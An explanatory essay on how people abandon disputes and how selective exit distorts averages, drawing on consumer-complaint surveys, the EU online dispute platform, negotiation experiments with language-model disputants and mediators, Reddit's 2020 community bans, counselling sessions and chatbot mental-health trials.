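A buyer who blocks a threatening seller and writes off $60 has dropped the claim, but may resent the loss for years. Sociologists of law call this "lumping it", which means bearing a loss without pursuing a claim. They study grievances over months or years rather than in single chats, so they can ask what happened before anyone complained and after the complaint failed.

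### Naming, blaming and claiming

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, described three steps that turn a bad experience into a dispute:

1. Naming: a person recognises that something has harmed them.
2. Blaming: they hold somebody else responsible and believe that something could be done about it. They now have a grievance.
3. Claiming: they tell whoever is responsible and ask for a remedy.

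If the other side rejects the claim, even partly, the two have a dispute.

Their example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. For a long time, the workers took for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years on the job. They named the injury when they came to see it as a disease, and blamed someone when they held their employer or the manufacturer responsible. A count of complaints before then would have been very low, although many workers were already ill.

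Felstiner and colleagues count a delay as a rejection if the person making the claim sees the delay as resistance. A shop that ignores a refund request for three weeks may therefore be in a dispute, even though its records contain no refusal.

Most problems drop out before this point because people don't notice the harm, don't blame anyone for it, or complain to their friends but not to whoever is responsible. People can also change how they see a problem without telling anyone. One buyer may decide that they misread the size chart, while another gets angrier after hearing that the shop has treated other people the same way. If neither writes to the shop, its log will look the same for both.

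The buyer who misread the size chart shows why a dropped claim isn't always a failure. If they sincerely think the mistake was theirs, and still think so a month later, the dispute is resolved even though they got no money. A buyer who has been talked out of a good claim is harder to classify. Felstiner and colleagues cite research on lawyers who "cool out" consumers by persuading them that a grievance isn't serious or isn't worth pursuing. A support agent who wrongly tells a buyer they have no right to a refund could have the same effect. The buyer might honestly report that the matter was settled, so measuring resolution by the buyer's own view would miss the problem.

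Dropped grievances can also come back. A television programme in Chicago reported that a woman had won damages from the police after a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. In Hirschman's terms, they had learned from the programme that voice could work.

Felstiner and colleagues went further, arguing that people never completely let bygones be bygones. Taken literally, this would mean no dispute is ever resolved, which is one reason to judge resolution over a stated period. In *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, Hammerslev draws on 572 articles that use or cite the three steps, and treats the early phase as one people can go through repeatedly rather than in a straight line.

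### How many people never complain

Miller and Sarat (1980), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, collected the results of seven American surveys of people with a particular kind of problem:

| Problem | Share who made a claim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer purchases, 34 cities | 33% | 60% |
| Purchases by people on low incomes, New York City | 40% | "Few" |
| Consumer purchases, national survey | 50% | Not measured |
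| Used cars, three Midwestern states | 60% | "Most" |
| Consumer purchases, another national survey | 72% | 60% |
| Household appliances, Denver | 80% | 82% |
| Car accidents, New York City | 87% | 79% |

The surveys used different definitions, so the order of the rows is only a rough guide. Even the three general consumer surveys range from 33% to 72%. A company can't assume that a complaint rate measured among another company's customers applies to its own.

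The first row shows how much the resolution rate can depend on how we count people who say nothing. Of 100 people with a grievance, 33 complained. If the success rate refers to those who complained, about 20 of them got a good result and 13 didn't. The other 67 never complained. Counting silence as resolution would give a rate of 87%, and counting only successful complaints would give 20%. The true figure is probably in between, since some of the 67 will have fixed the problem themselves or stopped caring about it.

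Legal-needs surveys cover a wider range of problems, such as trouble with a landlord or an employer. Curran's 1977 survey, the most comprehensive one that Miller and Sarat discuss, covered 29 kinds of problem. More than 80% of the people who had experienced a problem said they had done something about it, but the share was about 95% for injuries and similar wrongs and only about 25% for problems with landlords. Tenants may have more to lose by complaining, because they have to go on living in the landlord's building.

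These figures cover only people who never acted. Curran defined action broadly, so they leave out people who wrote one letter, got no answer and gave up. Figures on court use measure abandonment even less directly. Legal Futures' *Only 5% of people with legal problems seek advice from solicitor* reports a British government survey in which about one in seven people considered going to court but decided against it. The main reasons were the cost of a lawyer (29%), the stress (28%) and court fees (25%). Some of these people may have given up, but others may have settled the matter without a court.

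Surveys probably miss some lumped disputes altogether. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* warns that people are likely to have particular trouble recalling disputes they avoided or lumped. Timing also matters, because somebody whose problem began a month before the interview has hardly had time to resolve it or give up. The American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* (2025) favours asking about the past 36 months, because most problems resolve within 12 or 24 months but some important kinds, such as those about government benefits, can take longer. The Ministry of Justice's *Legal Problem & Resolution Survey 2023*, which covered 10,323 adults in England and Wales, asked about the past 18 months.

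### Complaints that expired on the European platform

From 2016 to 2025, the European Union ran an online platform for disputes about online purchases. A consumer filed a complaint, and the platform notified the trader. The two then had 30 days to agree on an approved body to handle the dispute, such as a mediation service. If they did not agree in time, the platform closed the complaint automatically. Traders had no general obligation to take part.

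The table combines figures from two European Commission documents. *Annexes to COM(2017)744* (2017) covers the platform's first year, and *Functioning of the European ODR Platform* (2021) covers 2020.

| What happened to the complaint | February 2016 to February 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The platform closed it after 30 days | 85% | 89% |
| The trader refused to take part | 9% | 6% |
| Withdrawal | 4% | 4% |
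| It reached a dispute body | 2% | 1% |
| Number of formal complaints | More than 24,000 | 17,461 |

Even the 2% overstates how often the procedure worked. In the first year, the dispute bodies turned away about half of the cases they received, for example because the consumer hadn't tried to contact the trader first. Fewer than 1% of complaints reached a final outcome through a dispute body.

The consumers in the 89% had used voice by filing a complaint, and the silent party was usually the trader. Some traders may not have known about the complaint, since the Commission acknowledged that notices could go to the wrong email address or end up in a spam folder. An automatic closure is therefore very weak evidence of whether the consumer still wanted the money.

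The Commission also surveyed consumers for 2020. Of those who answered, 20% said their dispute had been resolved, on the platform or elsewhere, and 19% were still discussing it with the trader. Since only 1% of formal complaints reached a dispute body, some resolutions are clearly missing from the case records. The people still talking to the trader belong in neither the resolved nor the failed group.

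The survey doesn't show how many of the automatically closed complaints were resolved, though, because it also went to people who had used a newer feature called direct talks, which let them send the trader a draft complaint before filing it formally. There were 30,319 requests for direct talks that year, or 63% of all submissions. If the respondents had the same mix, an overall resolution rate of 20% could mean a rate anywhere from 0% to about 55% among the formal complaints. The upper figure assumes that direct talks never resolved anything, which is unlikely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

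The first report has a survey of exactly the right group, consumers whose complaints had closed automatically, but the Commission drew too much from it. It reported that about 44% of all complaints had ended in a settlement between the two sides. A footnote shows how it reached that figure:

- 34% came from the automatic closures. In the survey, 40% of these consumers said the trader had contacted them directly to solve the problem, and 40% of 85% is 34%. The Commission counted each contact as a settlement.
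- 6% came from traders who refused to use the platform but said they had solved the problem directly or were planning to.
- 4% came from withdrawals, "presumably because they had reached a settlement".

Most of the 44% are therefore only assumed to have been resolved. A trader who contacts a consumer may offer a full refund or a 10% voucher, and a consumer may withdraw because they are tired of the dispute. The Commission asked different people about different things for the two reports, so the fall from 44% to 20% does not mean that the platform got worse.

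The EU stopped accepting complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed the platform on 20 July. Wolters Kluwer's *End of an Era* (2025) lists low use among the reasons, since only about 200 cases a year on average reached a dispute body. That figure is a fair measure of how rarely the platform was used for its intended purpose, but it leaves out disputes that traders settled privately after getting the notice. The Commission had considered these settlements one of the platform's main benefits. However, it never compared the consumers involved with people who had just emailed the trader, so it could not show that the platform had caused the settlements.

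### What it pays to walk away

When an experiment has a "walk away" button, as in the KODIS jersey disputes, there is little doubt about who left and when. Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,025 of these disputes in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* and found that 19% ended without a resolution.

They compared this with 3% in *CaSiNo*, a collection of negotiations gathered by Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in which pairs of people played campsite neighbours dividing nine packages of food, water and firewood. Neither camper had wronged the other, so we would expect fewer of them to walk away. But the two experiments also paid people differently for leaving.

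In KODIS, each player first divided 100 points among four goals according to how much they cared about each. Players who settled earned a bonus of 3 cents for each point they achieved, up to $3. Walking away paid a fixed $0.70, about the same as a settlement worth 23 points.

Some quite ordinary settlements are worth less than that. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, report the average preferences of KODIS buyers:

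- 57 points for a refund
- 16 for getting the seller's bad review removed
- 14 for keeping their own review up
- 13 for an apology

In one KODIS dialogue, a player proposes that both sides remove their reviews, with no refund and no apologies. An average buyer would get 16 points ($0.48) from this deal, so walking away would pay 22 cents more.

In CaSiNo, a package was worth 5, 4 or 3 points, depending on how much the camper wanted that kind of item. All nine packages together were worth 36 points, or $3. Walking away gave each camper the equivalent of 5 points, or about $0.42. Even two packages of the least wanted item were worth 6 points, so almost any deal was better than leaving.

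The KODIS players therefore had more financial reason to leave, which may account for part of the gap. It can't be the whole explanation for differences between such studies, because people left most often in the one that paid them nothing for it:

| Study | Pay for walking away | Pay for the best settlement | Share that ended in a walk-away |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | $0.42 | $3.00 | 3% |
| KODIS | $0.70 | $3.00 | 19% |
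| Hale and Gratch | $0 | $3.00 | 53% |

Hale and Gratch used the KODIS scenario, but a language model played every buyer, which may have made agreement harder.

None of these payments closely matches what a real seller would face. A shop that walks away from a customer keeps the customer's money. The average seller in Hale and Gratch's experiment valued avoiding a refund at 39 points and keeping their own review up at 16. A real seller who walked away would get both, worth about 55 points, but the experiment scored walking away as zero. Real sellers may therefore be more willing to leave than these players were. Traders on the European platform could also usually ignore a complaint and keep the money.

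Anger also matters. Rakshit and colleagues found that in the quarter of disputes with the most self-reported frustration, 33% ended without agreement, compared with 6% in the quarter with the least. Players reported their frustration afterwards, so failing to agree may have made them remember more of it. Felstiner and colleagues had warned that a dispute's outcome can distort people's memory of it. But the messages show a similar pattern. Hale and colleagues had a language model rate the anger in each one. In disputes that ended in a walk-away, sellers tended to answer the buyer's anger with their own, and the buyer became angrier. In disputes that ended in agreement, sellers tended not to respond in kind, and buyers calmed down.

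Still, two thirds of the most frustrated pairs reached a settlement, so frustration does not reliably predict how any one dispute will end. A settlement does not guarantee satisfaction either. In CaSiNo, the correlation between the points people earned and their satisfaction with the outcome was only 0.38. Some campers were happy with a poor deal because they thought the other person had good reasons for wanting the items.

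A walk-away also ends only the conversation. In one KODIS dialogue, a buyer says they will report the seller to the Attorney General, and the seller walks away. Outside the experiment, that dispute might still be in its early stages.

### Simulated disputants

Testing a mediator on language models is cheaper than testing it on people, but the models may not leave when people would. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 KODIS disputes between people with simulated disputes in which one model played both sides. It used 250 simulations for each of four models and gave the models personalities and priorities that matched the human players' overall. The last column divides the walk-away rate by the average number of rounds.

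| Who played | Ended in a walk-away | Average rounds | Walk-aways per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18% | 8.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 11.6 | 4.6 |

The human rate is lower than the 19% in the larger analysis because Kwon and colleagues used only disputes between two people with complete personality data. The differences between models are much larger than this gap. Gemini's high rate comes partly from its longer conversations, which gave it more chances to leave, but it also left about twice as often per round as people did.

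A mediator that drives real people away could look harmless when tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because none of that model's disputes end in a walk-away. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, half of the disputes break down, so the mediator might get credit for solving a problem that is much rarer among people.

Choosing the model that seems most human in other ways doesn't solve this. Claude came closest to people in its mix of strategies, such as threats or appeals to facts. It also expressed more anger than people or the other three models did, yet it never walked away. Anger and exit often go together in human disputes, so a simulation with plenty of anger but no exits could mislead a researcher about which conversations are at risk.

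Simulated parties also have fewer ways to leave. In these simulations, every dispute continued until one model accepted an offer or walked away. A model doesn't get interrupted, lose its connection or decide that $75 isn't worth another ten minutes. A simulation could include silent exits, but the researcher would have to choose how often they happen, and the results would depend on that choice. These models all date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave quite differently, so researchers need to compare each new model's exits with those of people.

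### An AI mediator and the walk-away rate

Hale and Gratch tested AI mediation on 164 people who played the seller in the jersey dispute, with GPT-4o as the buyer. One group of sellers had an AI mediator, another had a human one, and a third had none. The human mediators were untrained people from the same recruitment site. The AI mediator used two models. GPT-5 mini read each new message and rated the need to step in from 1 to 10, and if the rating was above 7, GPT-5 wrote to the two parties. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about.

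GPT-4.1 then scored the emotions in the sellers' messages. After the AI mediator stepped in, the average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score for positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Human mediators produced no significant change. The group without a mediator also showed no significant change at the points where the AI would have stepped in. This makes it less likely that the sellers were cooling off by themselves.

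The negative score combined anger, fear and sadness. People's own ratings of the messages correlated moderately with the model's for anger (0.58), but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The result is therefore more convincing for anger than for the other two.

The effect on walk-aways is much less clear:

| Mediator | Disputes | Walk-aways | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
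| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

The AI group had the lowest walk-away rate, but differences this large would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.53). The mediator may still have affected exit. The AI group's rate was 7 percentage points lower than that of the group without a mediator, with a 95% interval from about 25 points lower to 11 points higher. Reliably detecting a true difference of 7 points would have required around 800 disputes in each group.

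A company that judged the mediator by tone alone would call it a success, although nearly half of the disputes still ended without a deal. The measure of tone may also be slightly too favourable, because a seller who walks away in response to the mediator writes no further messages to score. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the groups with more walk-aways showed no significant fall in the score.

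Scoring walk-aways as zero creates a similar problem for average outcome scores. Hale and Gratch found signs that the AI mediator helped people reach more valuable outcomes when the two sides cared about different things. The effect was significant for the sellers' points and just short of significant for the two sides' combined points (p = 0.056). But an average that includes zeros can rise because people made better deals or because fewer walked away. If every settlement were worth 110 combined points, the AI group would average 58 and the human-mediated group 46, even though their deals were equally good. Reporting the walk-away rate and the average value of a settlement separately would show which had changed.

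Even a declared exit can leave some doubt about who ended the dispute. In one dialogue with a human mediator, the seller writes that they don't negotiate with customers like this one and signs off with "Take care." The system then records that the buyer, played by GPT-4o, chose to walk away. Anyone looking only at the button press would attribute the exit to the wrong party.

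## Who leaves, and what their absence does to the average

A seller who walks away from a dispute writes no more messages, so any average taken afterwards describes only the sellers who stayed. If those who leave differ from those who stay, the average changes even when nobody's behaviour does. This selective exit can distort the figures of a forum, a counselling service or a clinical trial even if nobody scores the absent people as calm.

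### The arithmetic

Take a forum with 100 users. Twenty of them average a toxicity score of 0.5 and the other 80 average 0.1, so the average for the whole forum is

(20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.18

If the 20 leave, the average falls to 0.10. That is a drop of 44%, although every remaining user writes exactly as before.

The size of the drop depends on how many people leave and how different they are:

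drop in the average = e × (L − S)

where e is the share of users who leave, L is the leavers' average and S is the stayers' average, both measured before anybody left. Here the drop is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.08. If the leavers are no more toxic than the others, L − S is zero and the average stays the same however many people go.

Selective exit can also make a forum look worse. If 40 of the civil users leave because they are tired of the insults, the average rises from 0.18 to 0.23, though nobody has become ruder. If patients leave a clinic once they feel better, those still in treatment will be sicker on average than everyone the clinic has treated, however good the treatment is.

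Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing the same people before and after. The 80 users who stayed score 0.1 both times, which correctly shows no change. But the comparison gives no information about the 20 who left.

### Reddit's mass ban of 2020

In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 communities for promoting hate. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) compared what 16,540 regular users of 15 popular closed communities wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban. Of these users, 2,577 (15.6%) posted nothing in the seven months after it.

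Some of them would have stopped posting anyway. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison group of 16,937 people from three large communities that stayed open. Only 1.8% of that group stopped posting over the same period, so the ban probably caused most of the departures.

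The last row of this table combines the two rows above it:

| Users of the closed communities | Number | Average toxicity before | Average toxicity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,577 | 0.167 | No messages |
| Stayed | 13,963 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
| Everyone who was posting | 16,540 before, 13,963 after | 0.150 | 0.141 |

Comparing everyone who posted before the ban with everyone who posted after it would show a fall of 0.009 in the average. About a third of that fall comes from people leaving, and the rest from changes among those who stayed.

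In r/The_Donald, a large community of Trump supporters, the overall average fell from 0.149 to 0.145 after the ban, entirely because some users left. The 987 users who left had averaged 0.163, while the 3,145 who stayed averaged 0.145 both before and after the ban.

Across all 15 communities, toxicity among the people who stayed fell by 4.1%. The first study reported a 6.6% fall, but it used medians and had no comparison group. Cima and colleagues write that toxicity fell slightly in every community, but in their table the average rose in three. The safest reading is that the people who stayed became slightly less toxic overall.

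Users who were more toxic also left more often where there was no ban. In the comparison group, the few who stopped posting had an average toxicity of 0.145, compared with 0.120 for those who stayed. This gap is slightly larger than the gap among users of the closed communities. The ban led many more people to leave, but it doesn't seem to have made departures more selective. Any forum with ordinary turnover may therefore look slightly calmer over time, unless its new users are as toxic as the ones who left.

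Although the average change was small, some individual changes were large. About 5% of the people who stayed, or roughly 700 users, saw their score rise by more than 0.1. The researchers describe this as an increase of more than 70% from these users' earlier levels, but that percentage is relative to the group's average, not each person's own score. Someone who went from 0.30 to 0.41 would count with a rise of 37%, while someone who went from 0.04 to 0.12 would not, even though their score tripled.

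Most of the users who became much more toxic didn't post more or get more of a response than before, so their effect on other people was probably limited. They are still a reason to look at individual changes as well as the average, because in r/The_Donald the increases and decreases in toxicity cancelled each other out almost exactly.

Most of the fall in activity would probably have happened without the ban. Users of the closed communities wrote 32% fewer comments elsewhere on Reddit after it, which the first study called a marked reduction, but comments in the comparison group also fell by 28%. Both groups may have declined because people chosen for posting regularly tend to post less later.

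### How long someone has to be silent

Nobody on Reddit has to announce that they are leaving, so researchers have to decide how much silence counts as an exit. Tessa, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Trial-and-Error*, used two definitions on the same users:

- Hard abandonment means no comments at all in the seven months after the ban.
- Soft abandonment means no comments in the last three of those seven months, whatever the person did in the first four.

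The first definition gives an exit rate of 14.9% and the second 26.9%. The 14.9% is slightly below the earlier 15.6% because the researchers removed 297 accounts that turned out to have very little activity. Tessa and colleagues say there is no absolute boundary between leaving and staying, because some people leave at once, some drift away and others post occasionally. They chose the four-month cutoff partly because it gave their prediction models a more even balance of leavers and stayers.

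A fixed period of silence is also more likely to wrongly count people as having left if they rarely post. Suppose someone comments once every two months on average, at random times. The chance that they post nothing for three months is e^(−1.5), or 22%, even though their habits haven't changed. The chance of seven silent months is only 3%. A longer threshold avoids many of these false exits, but it misses people who left later and delays the result. Both definitions still count people as having left if they switch to a new account, keep reading without posting or come back in the eighth month.

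The least active users were the most likely to leave. Under the hard definition, 24% of those with 55 comments or fewer before the ban left, compared with 11% of those with more than 731. When Tessa and colleagues trained models to predict who would leave, measures of activity were the most useful, ahead of toxicity. Their best model was correct for 91% of users, but guessing that everyone would stay would have been correct for 85%.

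### Where people go

A person who leaves one forum may take the same arguments to another. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) examined r/The_Donald and r/Incels, two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers on the new sites, but users from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before.

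Selective exit also affects the average on the new site, because not everybody moves there. Suppose 30 members of a community have an average toxicity score of 0.4 and the other 70 average 0.1, for an overall average of 0.19. If only the 30 move, the new site starts with an average of 0.4, more than twice the old community's, even if the move has changed nobody's behavior. To find out whether moving makes people more toxic, researchers have to compare the same people's messages on both sites.

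Moving to another platform can also make people calmer. Cima and colleagues cite research by Mekacher and colleagues on people who went from Twitter to Gettr, a smaller social network. Politically polarised users were less toxic there, probably because they met fewer opponents. That would be another case where toxicity falls without a resolution, since people can keep a grudge when they have nobody to argue with.

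In their first study, Cima and colleagues warned that the departure of some of the most toxic users suggests "displacement rather than a resolution". This is plausible, given what happened to other communities, but they did not trace where the 2,577 users went, so some may have joined another site and others may have lost interest in arguing online.

### A calmer forum can still be a gain

Why the insults stopped makes little difference to a forum's readers. In the example of the 100 users, the forum really does become calmer for those who remain after the 20 leave.

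How much readers gain depends on how often the users who left had posted. If the 20 toxic users write ten messages each and the others write one, the average message scores 0.39 before they leave and 0.10 afterwards. If the toxic users write one message each and the others write ten, the average message score falls only from 0.11 to 0.10. The average per user falls from 0.18 to 0.10 in both cases, so it is a poor measure of what readers see. Since the least active users were the most likely to leave Reddit, the departures probably changed the average per message less than the average per user.

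The Reddit figures may still understate the benefit to other users because they exclude the closed communities, where the regular users had written 2.2 million comments in the months before the ban. There is also no sign that displaced users made the large communities that stayed open more toxic. Average toxicity among the comparison group was 0.120 before the ban and 0.119 after it.

The ban also drove away some people who had done little harm. The leavers' average toxicity was only 0.02 above the stayers', and scores varied by much more than that within each group, so many leavers must have been no more toxic than many stayers. Losing users also reduces a platform's income. Cima and colleagues see an ethical problem in making a minority resentful for a modest benefit to everyone else, though the benefit may seem larger to the people the closed communities attacked.

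This defence doesn't extend easily to a dispute between two people. If one of 100 forum users leaves, the other 99 may be better off, but if a buyer gives up on a refund, only the seller is left in the conversation.

### Counselling sessions without an ending

In a forum, selective exit changes who is in the average. In a single conversation, leaving can also change the pattern that the messages seem to show. In *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*, researchers analysed 6,207 first sessions at Open Up, a free text counselling service for young people in Hong Kong. GPT-4 labelled each message from the user as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). The researchers divided every session into five parts with equal numbers of messages, averaged the scores in each part, and used a statistical model to sort the sessions into three typical paths:

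| Path | Sessions | What happens to sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Dip, then rebound | 3,917 (63.1%) | Falls early, then rises, most clearly in the last part |
| Steady improvement | 1,171 (18.9%) | Stays level at first, then rises |
| Deterioration | 1,119 (18.0%) | Falls until the middle, then stays low |

Users left 28.6% of the sessions prematurely, without any sign that they were leaving. The odds of premature departure, meaning the number of sessions that ended this way divided by the number that didn't, were 9.76 times as high on the deteriorating path as on the dip-then-rebound path (95% interval 8.33 to 11.36). If the steady improvers left prematurely about as often as the dip-then-rebound group, about 70% of deteriorating sessions would have ended prematurely, compared with about 19% of the others. These percentages are rough because the researchers adjusted the odds ratio for other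 differences, such as users' distress and the length of the session.

The researchers suggest that the deteriorating sessions may reflect a mismatch between what people needed and what the counsellor offered. That may be true of many of them, but part of the link between stopping early and deterioration is probably mechanical, because a session that stops early can't show a later recovery.

Imagine a user whose ten messages score 0, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. They describe a problem, discuss what to do about it and finally thank the counsellor. Now imagine that the same user has to leave after the fifth message because a parent has walked in. The five parts of the session would then score as follows:

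| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User stays for ten messages | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| User leaves after five | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first five messages are the same in both sessions, but the full session looks like a dip and a rebound, while the short one looks like deterioration.

The researchers counted gratitude as positive, and people often express it when a conversation is ending. Someone who leaves without warning is unlikely to have written a closing "thank you", which would have raised the score for the last part of their session. Adjusting for session length doesn't solve this, because a long session can also end without a thank you.

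One way to measure the effect would be to cut the last two fifths of each session that ended properly and classify the shortened sessions again. If many of them then looked like deterioration, the odds ratio would mostly reflect the missing endings. If few did, the odds ratio would be much better evidence that people leave when a session is going badly.

The deteriorating group differed in ways that an early ending can't explain. Before the session began, its members were more likely to report recent thoughts of suicide or self-harm (odds ratio 1.28) or to name their family as their main concern (1.56). These differences are much smaller than the one for premature departure, but they suggest that interrupted sessions don't account for the whole group.

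At least 654 of the 1,773 premature departures, or 37%, came from people whose messages were improving or had rebounded. Only 1,119 sessions deteriorated, so this holds even if all of them ended prematurely.

### The sessions that never reach the analysis

The 6,207 sessions were what remained after several rounds of selection. The researchers started with 222,005 sessions and removed

- 149,739 with fewer than four exchanges of messages (67.4%)
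- 46,895 repeat visits
- 947 that were not in Cantonese
- 8,906 in which the user had not answered a survey beforehand

The researchers then took a random 40% of the rest. Random sampling makes the results less precise but doesn't favour any kind of user. The other steps might favour some kinds, and the sessions they dropped for lack of a survey did differ somewhat from those they kept.

The first step matters most here because, like the six-message minimum in Anthropic's study of Claude, it removes the earliest exits. This exclusion is sensible because some people log on without showing any intention of using the service. But if one in ten of the short sessions came from somebody who gave up after an unhelpful reply, and 28.6% of all the longer sessions ended in premature departure, the overall rate would rise to about 41%. Nobody knows the real proportion, and a few of the short sessions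 may have ended because the first reply was enough.

Open Up's satisfaction figure has a similar gap, because only 20.7% of users answered the survey after the session. Of those who did, 83% said the session had been helpful. That figure would be accurate for all users if satisfied and dissatisfied people were equally likely to answer. The true share would be 71% if satisfied people were twice as likely to answer, and 91% if dissatisfied people were, perhaps because they wanted to complain. Someone who left in the middle of a session seems less likely to fill in a survey at the end, which makes the lower figure somewhat more plausible, but the responses alone don't show which group was more likely to answer.

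### People who drop out of chatbot trials

A randomised trial begins with groups that are alike on average, so comparing their results is fair. Selective exit can undo this, particularly if more people leave one group than the other.

Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, randomly assigned 285 Cantonese-speaking adults to a chatbot or a waiting list. The chatbot group had ten short conversations, one a day, on subjects such as stress, anger and loneliness. By the one-month follow-up, 51 people (17.9%) had dropped out: 38 of the 140 in the chatbot group (27%) and 13 of the 145 on the waiting list (9%).

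Those who dropped out had been less well from the start. Their average depression score was 9.57 on a scale from 0 to 27, compared with 7.03 for those who stayed, and their average anxiety score was 11.22 on a scale from 0 to 21, compared with 7.33. Because many of the most anxious people had gone, the chatbot group's average at follow-up was lower than it would otherwise have been. The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate the averages for everyone, including the people who had left:

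| Average anxiety | Chatbot group | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8.34 | 7.72 |
| At one month, people who answered | 6.40 | 6.73 |
| At one month, estimate for everyone | 7.03 | 6.87 |

Among the people who answered, the chatbot group was slightly less anxious than the waiting list, but in the estimates for everyone it was slightly more anxious. Although both differences are too small to show which group was better off, leaving out the people who didn't answer reversed the order. It also made the chatbot group's progress look better, with a fall in anxiety of 1.9 points instead of 1.3.

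The model uses each person's earlier scores and assumes that people who left would have changed in much the same way as similar people who stayed. Tong and colleagues couldn't check this, and they regretted not asking people why they left. The estimate of the chatbot's benefit is too high if the missing people got worse, and too low if many of them stopped because they felt better. The second possibility deserves some weight because people who join a trial at a particularly bad time often improve without any help.

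The difference between the groups may also have had little to do with the chatbot's quality. People on the waiting list still had the chatbots to look forward to after the study, while the others had already tried them. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combined 41 chatbot trials and found a pattern that fits this explanation. In trials of up to eight weeks, the odds of dropping out were about 1.5 times as high with a chatbot as on a waiting list. When the comparison group received something else to use, such as self-help material, the odds were about equal.

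Leaving the chatbot is also different from leaving the trial. In Tong and colleagues' study, 12 people gave up during their first conversation and never started another, while 47 finished all ten. People who received daily email reminders completed 7.9 conversations on average, compared with 5.1 for those who didn't, but they were not clearly less likely to drop out of the trial. If someone stops using the chatbot but still answers the questionnaires, their outcome is known, so their leaving doesn't distort the average.

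### How common dropout is

Across their 41 trials, Jabir and colleagues estimated that 21.8% of people in the chatbot groups dropped out before the end-of-treatment assessment. The rate was 18.1% in trials of up to eight weeks and 26.6% in longer ones. Dropout in individual trials ranged from zero to 71%. The 16% dropout in Tong and colleagues' chatbot group by the end of the ten days was therefore not unusual.

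Their finding that less healthy people leave may be less typical. Jabir and colleagues found no participant characteristic that reliably predicted dropout. Worse symptoms at the start were linked to leaving in only two of the six shorter trials that examined this, and in none of the longer ones. But *Effectiveness and Lessons Learned From an Occupational E-Mental Health Intervention*, which reports a more recent trial of a digital programme for employees, found higher depression, anxiety and stress among those who dropped out. Researchers therefore need to check who left each trial instead of assuming it was always the people who were worst off.

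Jabir and colleagues searched for trials only up to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Newer reviews don't suggest that the problem has gone away. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* covers 13 randomised trials. One had a dropout rate of 72%, and the others were missing around 10% of their data. *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions*, which also covers programmes without a chatbot, reports a median loss of 18.4%, with a range of 5.3% to 87%.

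Uneven dropout between groups is more worrying than high dropout. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, an analysis of 12 studies, identifies two trials in which the groups' dropout rates differed by 24 and 34 percentage points. The reviewers treat any difference above 15 points as a possible source of bias.

A made-up trial shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a chatbot has no effect at all, both groups have an average depression score of 8, and the people who leave have an average of 10. If 40% leave the chatbot group and 6% leave the comparison group, the remaining averages are

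(8 − 0.40 × 10) / 0.60 = 6.7 with the chatbot

(8 − 0.06 × 10) / 0.94 = 7.9 without it

The useless chatbot appears to lower depression scores by 1.2 points. For comparison, the chatbot group in Tong and colleagues' trial improved by an estimated 1.0 point over the first ten days.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, faced this risk in a three-week trial with 147 people. One group used a chatbot designed for therapy, another used ChatGPT and a third used neither. In the therapy chatbot group, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group. More people in the therapy chatbot group also dropped out of the trial itself, although the difference between the groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.08).

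The researchers therefore based their main results on everyone they had assigned to a group, including those who dropped out. In that analysis, both chatbots reduced depression on one of two scales, and neither was clearly better. An analysis of the finishers alone would have compared 39% of one chatbot's group with 62% of the other's, and those may have been quite different kinds of people.

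## Missing, censored or a different outcome

A buyer asks a shop for a refund on Monday, reads the answer and never writes again. An analyst can describe that exit in four ways, depending on the question:

| Description | Question it fits | What the exit means for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing outcome | Did the buyer consider the matter settled on Friday? | There is an answer, but nobody recorded it |
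| Censored outcome | How long did the matter take to settle? | Longer than the time up to the buyer's last message |
| Competing event | Did the buyer confirm a solution in this chat? | No, and they no longer can |
| Undefined outcome | Would the buyer have settled on Tuesday if they had stayed? | Nothing happened on Tuesday, so the answer depends on an imagined conversation |

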